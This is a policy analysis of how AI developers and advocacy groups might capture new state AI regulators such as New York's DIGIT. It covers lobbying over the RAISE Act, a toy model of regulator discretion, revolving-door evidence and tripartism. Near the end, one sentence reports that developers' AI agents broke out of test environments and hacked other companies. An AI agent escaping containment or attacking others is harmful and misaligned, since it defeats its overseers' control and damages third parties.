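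If legislatures can design an agency's procedures to favour the groups a law is meant to help, a practice known as deck-stacking, a vague purpose leaves less room for pressure than it seems to. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. Congress meant the reform to benefit some doctors at the expense of others. When the agency invited comments on its rules, it was more responsive to the doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to help. Balla cautions that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways. But his finding is evidence against the idea that an open comment process reliably protects a law's intended beneficiaries, and it may be relevant to AI rules, where developers bear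 most of the direct costs.

Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that later supervision will make up for a vague mandate. Legislators delegate the matters they lack the time, knowledge or political will to settle, and they are unlikely to have more of these when the agency needs supervising. Boushey and McGrath mention Texas lawmakers who returned from an eighteen-month break and complained that state agencies had "gone rogue" on hundreds of issues. Even so, Epstein and O'Halloran argue that agencies should be compared with the alternative, which is policy made in legislative committees. An interest group that can win a favourable rule from an agency might otherwise have won a tax loophole or a clause written for it in the bill.

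### A small model of pressure and discretion

Sam Peltzman's 1976 model shows how a regulator might compromise between competing groups. The regulator sets a price and wants political support. A higher price pleases the firms and annoys their customers, so the regulator raises it until another small increase would lose as much support as it gains. The price usually ends up between the competitive level and the monopoly level. Peltzman's regulator has no opinion about the right price, and no statute limits its choice.

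The model below adds both. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not estimate the behaviour of any real agency. Let x be the strictness of a rule, from 0 (no burden on developers) to 100 (the most severe rule anyone proposes). The statute allows any x between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. The regulator chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

(x − θ)² + k_D(x − d)² + k_A(x − a)²

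Here θ (theta) is the regulator's own judgement of the strictness that best serves the public, d is the level developers want, and a is the level advocates want. The numbers k_D and k_A measure how much pressure each group exerts. Each squared term is the discomfort of being far from one of the three positions, and a large gap hurts disproportionately. Setting the derivative to zero gives the regulator's choice:

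x* = (θ + k_D·d + k_A·a) / (1 + k_D + k_A)

This is a weighted average of the three positions, with a weight of 1 on the regulator's own judgement. If the result falls outside the statute's limits, the regulator takes the nearest limit.

Suppose developers want 10 and advocates want 90. The table shows what the regulator chooses under a broad statute that allows anything from 0 to 100 and under a narrow one that allows only 45 to 55.

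| Regulator's judgement θ | Developers' pressure k_D | Advocates' pressure k_A | Choice under 0–100 | Choice under 45–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 36.7 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1 | 63.3 | 55 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 55 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.25 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 56.7 | 55 |

When θ is 50 and developers press four times as hard as advocates, the regulator drifts by 13.3 points under the broad statute and 5 points under the narrow one. If advocates press four times as hard as developers instead, the regulator drifts by the same amounts in the other direction.

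When both groups press equally hard, the regulator chooses 50, as it would if nobody had lobbied, but only because 50 is midway between what the two groups want. If θ is 70, equal pressure pulls the choice down to 56.7, a shift of 13.3 toward the developers. A regulator that compromises between two lobbies is therefore not necessarily neutral.

The rows with θ at 70 also show a drawback of narrow limits. Suppose the legislature chose a range of 45 to 55 when 50 looked right, and new evidence then convinces the regulator that AI systems are more dangerous than anyone thought. An unpressured regulator wants 70 but has to stop at 55, while a regulator under heavy developer pressure chooses 45.6 with or without the limits. In this case the limits restrain only the unpressured regulator. Different numbers would give a different balance, but limits help only while the legislature's idea of the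 right range remains roughly correct.

An outsider sees the rule but not θ. A choice of 36.7 could come from a regulator that thinks 50 is right but gave in to pressure, or from one that thinks 36.7 is right and faced no pressure. The limits in a narrow statute give the outsider some idea of what the legislature thought reasonable, but a statute that requires only "ethical" AI provides no such reference point.

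The model takes the statute's limits as given, but a legislature may be captured when it sets them. If developers persuaded legislators to allow only 0 to 20, the regulator in the example would choose 20 with or without lobbying. The agency would show no drift, although the policy would be close to what developers wanted. A small example is the base-closing law's seemingly prudent requirement that a closure pay for itself within six years. Epstein and O'Halloran report that the clause came from a congressman whose district included Fort Monroe, where clearing old refuse, including unexploded Civil War shells, would have cost more than closing the base saved for at least twenty-five years. The commission left Fort Monroe off its closure list.

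Pressure can also change θ. If developers supply most of the evidence on what their systems can do, they may convince the regulator that 30 is the right level. The regulator would then choose 30 without pressure, and could honestly say so. Information capture, in which a regulator depends on the firms for technical facts, can work like this. The narrow statute would at least stop the regulator at 45.

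The model makes two other simplifications that matter for AI. It fixes the amount of pressure in advance, but a wide range probably attracts more pressure because there is more to win. It also assumes that developers want leniency, but d could be higher than θ for a large incumbent that gains from keeping rivals out.

### Whether new agencies are easier to influence

Much of the worry about the new AI bodies comes from their lack of past decisions. An established regulator can refuse a request by pointing to how it has treated others, and outsiders can compare its latest decision with earlier ones. A new regulator's first decisions also become precedents, so a group that gets its way early may benefit for years. The opportunity to influence a rule can pass quickly, since state agencies in Boushey and McGrath's data took an average of 113 days to finalize a proposed rule.

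A small staff makes matters worse because fewer people can check what developers or advocates tell the agency. It may also make the agency less likely to obey its statute. A 2004 article by John Huber and Nolan McCarty, as summarised in student notes on Wikisum, argues that a poorly functioning agency has to move much further from its own preferences to lower the risk of breaking the law, and that at some point it stops thinking the effort worthwhile.

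New agencies also usually lack a settled constituency that will defend them when they anger someone powerful. Boushey and McGrath, drawing on Daniel Carpenter's work, describe agencies that earn a reputation for competence and, with it, the freedom to act without direct orders. Building that reputation takes time, but some of the AI regulators can rely on an existing one. DIGIT is new, but it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised New York's banks and insurers. Colorado gave its AI duties to an attorney general's office with experienced lawyers.

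The opposite argument, based on Bernstein's life cycle, is that capture takes time. Companies need time to learn which officials matter and to build relationships with them, and few people have moved between a new agency and the industry. Public attention is also likely to be greatest just after a law passes. Weingast's budget evidence gives the cycle some support.

The two arguments are compatible, because pressure moves a new agency further, and the groups applying that pressure change as the agency ages. In the model, a new agency would put less weight on its own judgement. In the first lobbying example, lowering that weight from 1 to 0.5 moves the agency's choice from 36.7 to 32.9, and raising it to 2 as the agency matures moves the choice to 40.8. Bernstein's cycle corresponds to a change in the two pressures. With its own judgement at 50 throughout, an agency chooses 63.3 when it starts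 with strong advocates and weak developers, and 36.7 once the advocates have moved on and the developers have organised.

On this view, a new AI regulator that is tough on developers in its first two years may simply be responding to the advocates who are still paying attention. DIGIT takes up its duties under the frontier-model law in January 2027, when public interest in AI will be high. How it behaves after campaigners move on to another issue will be better evidence of its independence than its early record.

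## How AI developers can gain influence over a regulator

AI developers can first influence a regulator while legislators are drafting its enabling statute. A developer that gets a duty deleted from a bill never has to argue with an agency about enforcing it. New York's frontier-model law is an unusually well-documented example because the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 and the amendments that replaced it in March 2026 are both public, and journalists saw the governor's proposal in between.

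### Drafting the law

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year. The two sides negotiate these changes in private. The bill that reached Governor Hochul, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon or autonomous crime that kills or seriously injures a hundred people. Her draft crossed out the whole bill and substituted language nearly identical to California's law, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Legislators then won back some provisions, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Several details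 in the table's middle column come from Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which is based on two people who had seen the draft.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the proposal |
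| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only after harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
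| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The ban was the bill's most direct restraint on releasing a model, so its deletion probably matters most. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also omits the attorney general's express power to ask a court for an injunction. The amended text is stronger in some respects, however. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from a hundred victims to more than fifty, and it creates DIGIT, an office the June bill did not mention. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two sponsors, named the new office among the legislators' gains.

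Industry groups had lobbied against the bill for months. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported in August that the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. By November, the trade association NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz supports, were pressing Governor Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Hochul did not veto the bill, but her proposal removed key provisions that the industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

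A desire for consistency between states could explain much of the rewrite without any improper influence. Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State that matching California would in effect create a national standard. A company that offers the same model everywhere saves money if two states require the same report in the same form, and a governor could find that argument persuasive on its merits. Hochul's proposal also went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the June bill's wording.

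Consistency with California's law is a good reason to borrow its definitions but a poor reason to delete the ban on dangerous releases, since a developer could have obeyed both the ban and California's law. Legislators also restored the 72-hour deadline, which differs from California's fifteen days, and Hochul still signed.

By copying California's law, New York also adopted the results of earlier lobbying there, so the industry did not need to win each point again in Albany. San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments to the California bill, SB 53, cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed third-party audits, and that lobbyists had complained about early drafts. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier versions would also have let the attorney general write rules on the law's key definitions. In the final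 version, a state department only recommends changes to the legislature. San Francisco Public Press asked for records of the California sponsor's contacts with industry, but legislative officials declined to release them, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which change.

The same outlet calculated that the industry-friendly provisions in New York's amendments match California's text by about 95%. That figure covers only the provisions the outlet classified as industry-friendly, so it is good evidence of copying but shows little about how far the law as a whole favors developers.

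Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture, the New York evidence is strongest on intent, because companies and investors openly spent money to stop or weaken the bill. If the June bill represents the public interest, there was also a clear shift away from it. San Francisco Public Press reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported that bill in polls and that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators were in favor. But Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the purposes of enacted laws, and that standard gives a different answer, because the same legislature approved the amendments and the governor signed them. No one can say how much of the change Hochul would have made without the lobbying. The industry very likely influenced the drafting, but the public evidence is not enough to call the result capture.

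#### Whose practices the law treats as normal

The amendments also added findings, the opening statements in which a legislature explains why it is acting, which the June bill lacked. The eighth finding credits the major developers with having "voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. It follows almost word for word a finding in the California law, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The finding then justifies mandatory disclosure on the grounds that not all developers disclose enough. In a dispute over how detailed a framework must be, a developer could cite the first half to DIGIT as a sign that legislators approved of existing practice, and an advocacy group could cite the second.

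Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Such a law costs the leading developers little and may cost others more. The commentator Erick Erickson goes further in his Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), arguing that leading AI companies want Congress to require third-party audits because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot.

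New York's amendments fit that theory poorly. They require no audit, and the revenue threshold exempts start-ups with enormous computing bills but few sales from the heaviest duties. That suits venture capital firms, which invest in such start-ups, but is less obviously good for an incumbent that wants its challengers to carry the same burden. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. The New York campaign is consistent with that, since its backers mostly wanted less regulation.

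Tech:NYC praised the alignment with California in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) and called the plan for DIGIT "forward-thinking" in its *Statement on the 2026 State of the State Address* (2026). Legislators who had fought the industry also claimed the office as a victory, so Tech:NYC's approval does not show that the industry expects to control it.

### Supplying technical information

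Once DIGIT starts work, it will get most of its information about frontier models from the companies that make them, which also choose the tests behind their risk summaries. If DIGIT cannot repeat those tests, it may gradually adopt the developers' judgment of which results are serious. Dickinson distrusts technology-specific regulation partly because of this kind of dependence. Agencies that lack expertise turn to the dominant firms for it, which he thinks invites capture.

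For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed seventeen AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen described advocacy, ten described the capture of academic research, and nine described companies managing what information reaches officials. The experts' main worries were that the United States would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The interviews are a good list of possible channels of influence, but they record expert opinion and cannot show how often each channel works.

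In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues looked for direct evidence. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, for requests for public comment on AI, and kept 40 that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These requests had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. On a test set labelled by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the form of the citation.

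At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. The ratio was 2.3 for civil society groups, 2.2 for government bodies and 1.7 for trade associations. One would expect more citations from businesses if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more often than individual companies did, which may mean that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

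Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of it. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture.

That conclusion is narrow, partly because a citation count does not measure technical information. A company that describes unpublished results from its own laboratory may cite nothing, and an agency has the most trouble checking such claims. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out the total volume of material, which is a large part of what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner meant by information capture in 2010. The study could not measure the comments' effect on officials. Among the earlier studies that Tran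 and colleagues review, the first ones found little sign that business comments disproportionately influenced federal rules, while later ones with more data found that they did. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

All of this evidence is indirect for state regulators. Federal requests for comment on AI attract thousands of submissions, including many from universities and national campaign groups. A state rulemaking will often attract fewer, and a trade association with a local office could easily supply a large share of them. Many of the federal requests were for general advice and never produced a binding rule, so companies had less at stake than they do over, for example, Colorado's definition of material influence. Comments are also a small part of what a frontier-model regulator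 reads. DIGIT's incident reports and risk summaries will be confidential, so universities cannot submit competing accounts of incidents they haven't heard about.

### Hiring

A regulator can respond to this dependence by hiring people who already understand the industry. DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, has such a background. In September 2026 Hochul announced that he would be the office's deputy director and would oversee the law's introduction. He had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

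People who worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms with a stake in its decisions, fear that a recruit from industry will see problems as the industry does. Gilman is a weak example because he came from a security company, which is in a different business from the developers DIGIT will oversee. Companies that sell security and compliance tools can benefit from demanding rules, so any sympathy he brought with him could as easily favour stricter rules as lenient ones. The office also needs staff who can tell a serious compliance programme from one that exists for show, and people usually learn that inside a company. Without such staff, it would have to rely even more on what developers tell it.

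Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) examined whether government inspectors of Australian nursing homes were softer on the industry if they had come from it. It found only limited support for this idea. It also found that capture was at least three attitudes, any of which an inspector could have without the others: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulties that homes faced in meeting standards, and lacking toughness.

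The evidence on officials who leave for industry jobs is more worrying. In *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (2021), the economist Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva followed the careers of US state insurance commissioners, whose duties include checking that insurers can pay their claims. More than a third went on to work in the insurance industry, and they had been more lenient in office than the others. Part of the difference may come from the kind of person who wants an industry job, but commissioners who hope for one also have a clear financial incentive to be lenient.

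Her study is the closest comparison for New York, because the superintendent who oversees DIGIT also regulates the state's insurers. Nursing-home inspectors are a more distant comparison because their work and job prospects are less similar. AI companies can pay far more than a state government, so the risk at DIGIT probably comes more from where its first employees hope to work next than from where they worked before. Cooling-off rules, which make officials wait before taking such jobs, address that risk directly.

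### Political money

Companies spend money to lobby officials and to help choose them. In 2025, companies and other interests spent a record $384.8 million lobbying New York's state and city governments on all subjects, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026). The known spending on the campaign against the frontier-model bill was much smaller. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other bills. One contract called for recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions, social media and community outreach. A legislator who received these messages might have taken them for spontaneous public concern. Alphabet and Meta lobbied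 too, concentrating their spending on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

Election spending is much larger. The best-known AI industry committee is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) put the pledges to it at $100 million, and San Francisco Public Press reported that it raised $50 million late in 2025. Meta separately put $65 million into two super PACs that focus mostly on California candidates. The newsletter *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes Meta's money more broadly, as an effort to elect AI-friendly state officials. These figures mix pledges, receipts and planned spending, so their total would be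 misleading.

Leading the Future's early targets included Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the frontier-model bill with Gounardes and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An affiliated committee released its first advertisement against him in December 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the bill. Dayen wrote in The American Prospect that the advertisement attacked Bores for a bill that "hands AI to state regulators". Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that the opposition to Bores was entirely about the AI bill.

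Spending like this could influence legislation even if its target wins. A legislator in another state who is considering sponsoring a similar bill may see what happened to Bores and choose a different issue. That effect would not appear in vote counts, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

It is also uncertain whether the money influenced Hochul. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the super PAC had frightened her, but her spokesperson said campaign donations had no effect on government decisions. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, a Leading the Future backer, had recently held fundraisers for her. The bill's supporters raised money for her too, including nearly $250,000 at an event Bores co-hosted in October 2025. If donations alone decided the matter, that event should have had some effect, and some of Dayen's sources suspected she had delayed acting on the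 bill to raise money from both sides. The attack advertisement appeared in the same week as her proposal, so it is very unlikely to have prompted a complete redraft, although the super PAC's hostility to Bores was public by late November.

Campaign donors can influence Colorado's attorney general, who is elected, more directly than they can influence DIGIT's staff, who answer to a superintendent whom the governor appoints. A donor who wanted to influence DIGIT's staff through elections would have to do so through the governor's race.

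These reports describe no crimes, but the effort to pass Ohio's House Bill 6 did involve one. The 2019 law made electricity customers pay more than $1 billion to support two nuclear power plants that had belonged to a subsidiary of the utility company FirstEnergy. Prosecutors showed that FirstEnergy and its affiliates had sent about $60 million to a nonprofit group controlled by Larry Householder, who used the money to become speaker of the Ohio House, pass the bill and defeat a campaign to repeal it. A federal jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

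In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company belonging to the man who was about to become chair of Ohio's utilities commission, in return for his help as an official. He was later charged, pleaded not guilty and died before trial.

A company may lawfully support politicians who already agree with it and hope to benefit, but it may not buy a particular official act. Lawful support and bribery can look alike from outside, particularly when the money passes through a nonprofit that does not name its donors. In Ohio, investigators established that there was a bargain using wiretaps, text messages and bank records, which no journalist or rival lobbyist could have obtained.

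### Threats to sue, to leave or to seek federal override

A developer can also influence a regulator by making a strict rule more burdensome to adopt, most simply by threatening a lawsuit. An office with few lawyers may prefer a narrower rule that nobody challenges to a broader one that it has to defend for years. Such threats are credible, since Elon Musk's company xAI has already sued over a state AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* sets out arguments that opponents could use against New York's law, including that mandatory disclosure compels speech and that one state's rules in practice govern a company's conduct nationwide.

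In the study of 854 federal rules mentioned earlier, Alexander Love found that agencies often cited comments from well-resourced critics and then rejected them. He interprets this as a way to build a record that will survive in court while keeping control of the policy. If he is right, the threat of a lawsuit makes an agency explain itself more carefully but doesn't necessarily make it give in. Federal agencies have large legal departments, though, so a new state office might behave differently.

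Threats to leave the state are less convincing. An opinion article in amNewYork, *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, warned that the bill could drive developers and investors to less restrictive states. But the law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. A company that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it also stopped serving customers in New York, which few would want to do. The threat carries more weight with a governor who wants jobs and investment than with the office that enforces the law, so it probably has the most influence while a bill is still being negotiated.

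Developers cannot carry out the threat of federal override themselves, but they can ask Congress or the president to displace state laws, and some have lobbied hard for a single national framework. Congress had not passed one by the end of 2025, but that December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Spangler reports that the order also announced a litigation task force for this purpose. A state regulator that expects a federal lawsuit has a reason to choose mild rules that won't attract attention. San Francisco Public Press argues that the industry failed to get a single standard from Washington but got something almost as good from two closely aligned state laws.

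The pressure can also backfire. Hochul gave federal inaction as her reason for signing New York's law. By September 2026, after developers' AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, she was calling Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility" and saying the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems.

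## How advocacy groups can gain influence over a regulator

An advocacy group can rarely outspend an AI developer, so its influence over a regulator usually begins with the campaign to create the regulator. By the time the agency opens, the group has helped persuade legislators that AI needs oversight, knows the statute well, and is one of the few organisations outside the industry with detailed views on its provisions.

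Advocacy groups can also gain influence through staffing. A new agency needs people who understand AI, and it may be wary of hiring them from developers. Civil rights, privacy and AI safety organisations are the obvious alternative, and their employees are more likely than a developer's engineers to accept a state salary. Foundations can make the move easier. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. DIGIT's first full-time hire, though, came from a security company.

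A mandate to keep AI "ethical" also changes whose knowledge seems relevant. An engineer can measure how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, but whether that rate is acceptable is a moral question, and people who have worked on discrimination for years will look like the experts. An essay by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, grants that many AI safety advocates are sincere. It suggests that their repeated contact with officials makes some ways of describing a problem seem legitimate and pushes others aside, especially when the technology is new and officials know little about it.

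In Bernstein's life cycle, the agency is left alone with the industry once the public's attention moves on. But an organisation with a foundation grant and paid staff can stay involved after volunteers and reporters have left. Public attention may also return. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, report that federal enforcement of the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of its 1977 peak by 1982, but after a backlash it was 30% above the 1977 level by 1984.

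Outsiders will find the effect of staffing hardest to see. In the model of pressure and discretion above, staff who share a movement's views change θ, the regulator's own judgement, so its rules move toward the movement's position without any lobbying. This is capture only if the movement arranged the hiring, since a governor who won an election by promising strict AI rules may also appoint people who believe in them.

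### A formal seat for advocacy groups

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, wanted advocacy groups to have more influence over regulators. They started from the dilemma that an agency familiar with the companies it regulates can overlook technicalities in return for real improvements, but is also easier to capture or corrupt. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies had found them less likely to prosecute when they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and recruited from that industry. Frontier AI, with a handful of developers in one industry, has most of these features.

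An example invented by the political scientist John Scholz illustrates the value of trust. A factory that emits sulphur can pursue the goal of the rules or evade them, and the agency can enforce them flexibly or by the letter.

| Factory | Agency | Sulphur removed | Cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
| Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
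| Pursues the goal | By the letter | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Evades | By the letter | 75 tons | $3 million |

Each side can gain in the short term by not cooperating. The factory saves $1 million by evading a flexible agency. The agency gains 25 tons by waiting until the factory has installed a cheap new process and then demanding the expensive equipment that the rules specify. If neither cooperates, they end up with 75 tons at $3 million, which is worse for each than 100 tons at $2 million. When they expect to keep dealing with each other, both can do better by cooperating and retaliating only when the other cheats.

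Capture can destroy this arrangement, because a captured agency does not retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite write the agency's aim as a weighted average:

α × (the company's payoff) + (1 − α) × (the public's payoff)

At α = 1 the agency wants exactly what the company wants. At α = 0 it ignores the company's costs, so it is most tempted to demand the extra 25 tons. Some industry influence can therefore be useful. It is called efficient capture when it stops an agency from making unreasonable demands on a cooperating company.

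Their remedy for the harmful kinds of capture is tripartism, in which an advocacy group becomes a third party to regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. A company that wanted to cheat would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. With N such groups, each as costly to influence as the agency, winning over everyone would cost N + 1 times as much as winning over the agency alone. The company might also meet an activist it could not win over at any price, and would then have wasted its money on the rest.

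Ayres and Braithwaite accept that a company might capture the advocacy group too. They rely on competition to protect against this, since rival groups can contest the seat and members can replace leaders who have grown too close to the company. Leaders may also serve some other interest, for example by using the group to enter party politics.

Ayres and Braithwaite worry more about a zealous group, which presses for punishment even when a company is cooperating. Activists may value a reputation as fighters, union leaders can win votes by putting up a good fight and losing, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Ayres and Braithwaite think excluding groups makes this worse, partly because a group with no real power can offer its members only symbolic victories.

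The table shows another reason. A group that cares only about sulphur and cannot tell whether the factory is cheating should always prefer enforcement by the letter, since 125 tons is better than 100 and 75 is better than 50. A group with access to the facts can ask the regulator to punish only cheats. New York's frontier-model law leaves advocates uninformed by keeping incident reports confidential, so on this theory they will tend to ask DIGIT for the strictest option. Showing the reports to a vetted group might make its demands more reasonable, but each additional reader makes it more likely that details of a security weakness will leak.

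The evidence for tripartism is thin. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in thirty-four states and found it less effective where labour was more involved, which seems to count against the idea. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and that bad enforcement may cause complaints. They add that a right to complain is far weaker than a seat at the negotiating table. Both objections are fair, but they leave no direct evidence in favour of a seat. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes its case as purely theoretical. A published response, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence.

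The mathematical model also gives the advocacy group the same aims as an uncaptured agency, so it cannot represent a group whose priorities differ from the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite justify this by assuming that officials can find a group whose mission matches the statute, such as an environmental group for an environmental law. A law requiring "ethical" AI gives no such guidance. A civil rights organisation, a church and an association of start-ups could all claim the seat, and whoever filled it would largely decide what "ethical" meant. The scheme is also meant for carrying out settled rules, whereas a new regulator with a broad mandate has to settle them first.

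### Bootleggers and Baptists

Advocates can also help a company capture a regulator without meaning to. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol when legal sellers were closed. Yandle, then the executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared losing costly regulations.

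Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that durable social regulation needs both moral campaigners and companies that profit from it. The campaigners give politicians a reason they can defend in public, and they watch over enforcement so the companies don't have to. The companies pay for much of the politics and care mainly about the details of the rules. Bootleggers, for example, want a ban on Sunday liquor sales but not on Sunday drinking, because they need customers.

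Yandle's best example is a 1977 federal clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because cleaner western coal lost much of its advantage. Yandle suggests looking for this kind of coalition where a law prescribes a particular technology, exempts existing firms or treats newcomers more strictly.

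A column at Econlib objects that the theory ignores voters or treats them as dupes, though their anger may be what gets a law passed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist, found the pattern in every administration its author had worked in, but with a different moral argument winning each time. That matters for Texas, whose AI council must look for tools that technology companies use for censorship. An anti-censorship group could fill the Baptists' role there as easily as a civil rights group could in Colorado.

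In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, with people who fear the technology as the Baptists. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has since used it to argue against state laws. In *The Precautionary Empire*, published on the firm's website, McCune (2025) writes that wealthy philanthropies and established corporations fund advocacy groups whose work protects incumbents, and he counts New York's frontier-model bill among the burdensome proposals. R Street adds that competition is reducing the leading developers' profits, which gives them a reason to want rules that are harder on smaller rivals.

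The New York record supports only part of this. There were sincere campaigners, but the best-documented corporate spending, including Andreessen Horowitz's own, was against the bill. The law also lacks stricter treatment of newcomers, one of the signs Yandle looks for. A better candidate for the bootlegger might be Anthropic, a large AI developer. Crozier (2026) alleges in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Even if that is correct, an accuser would need to show that a particular rule benefits Anthropic at its rivals' expense and that the company sought it for that reason.

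### Published criticisms of AI advocates

The Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024) gives the fullest account of how an ideology could shape AI rules without an obvious political fight. "DEI" stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. In January 2021 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards, to produce a framework for managing AI risks. The agency published it two years later, under a new administration. According to the framework, bias can arise without intent to discriminate, and a system may be unfair even after its makers have reduced harmful bias, because it may still worsen existing disparities.

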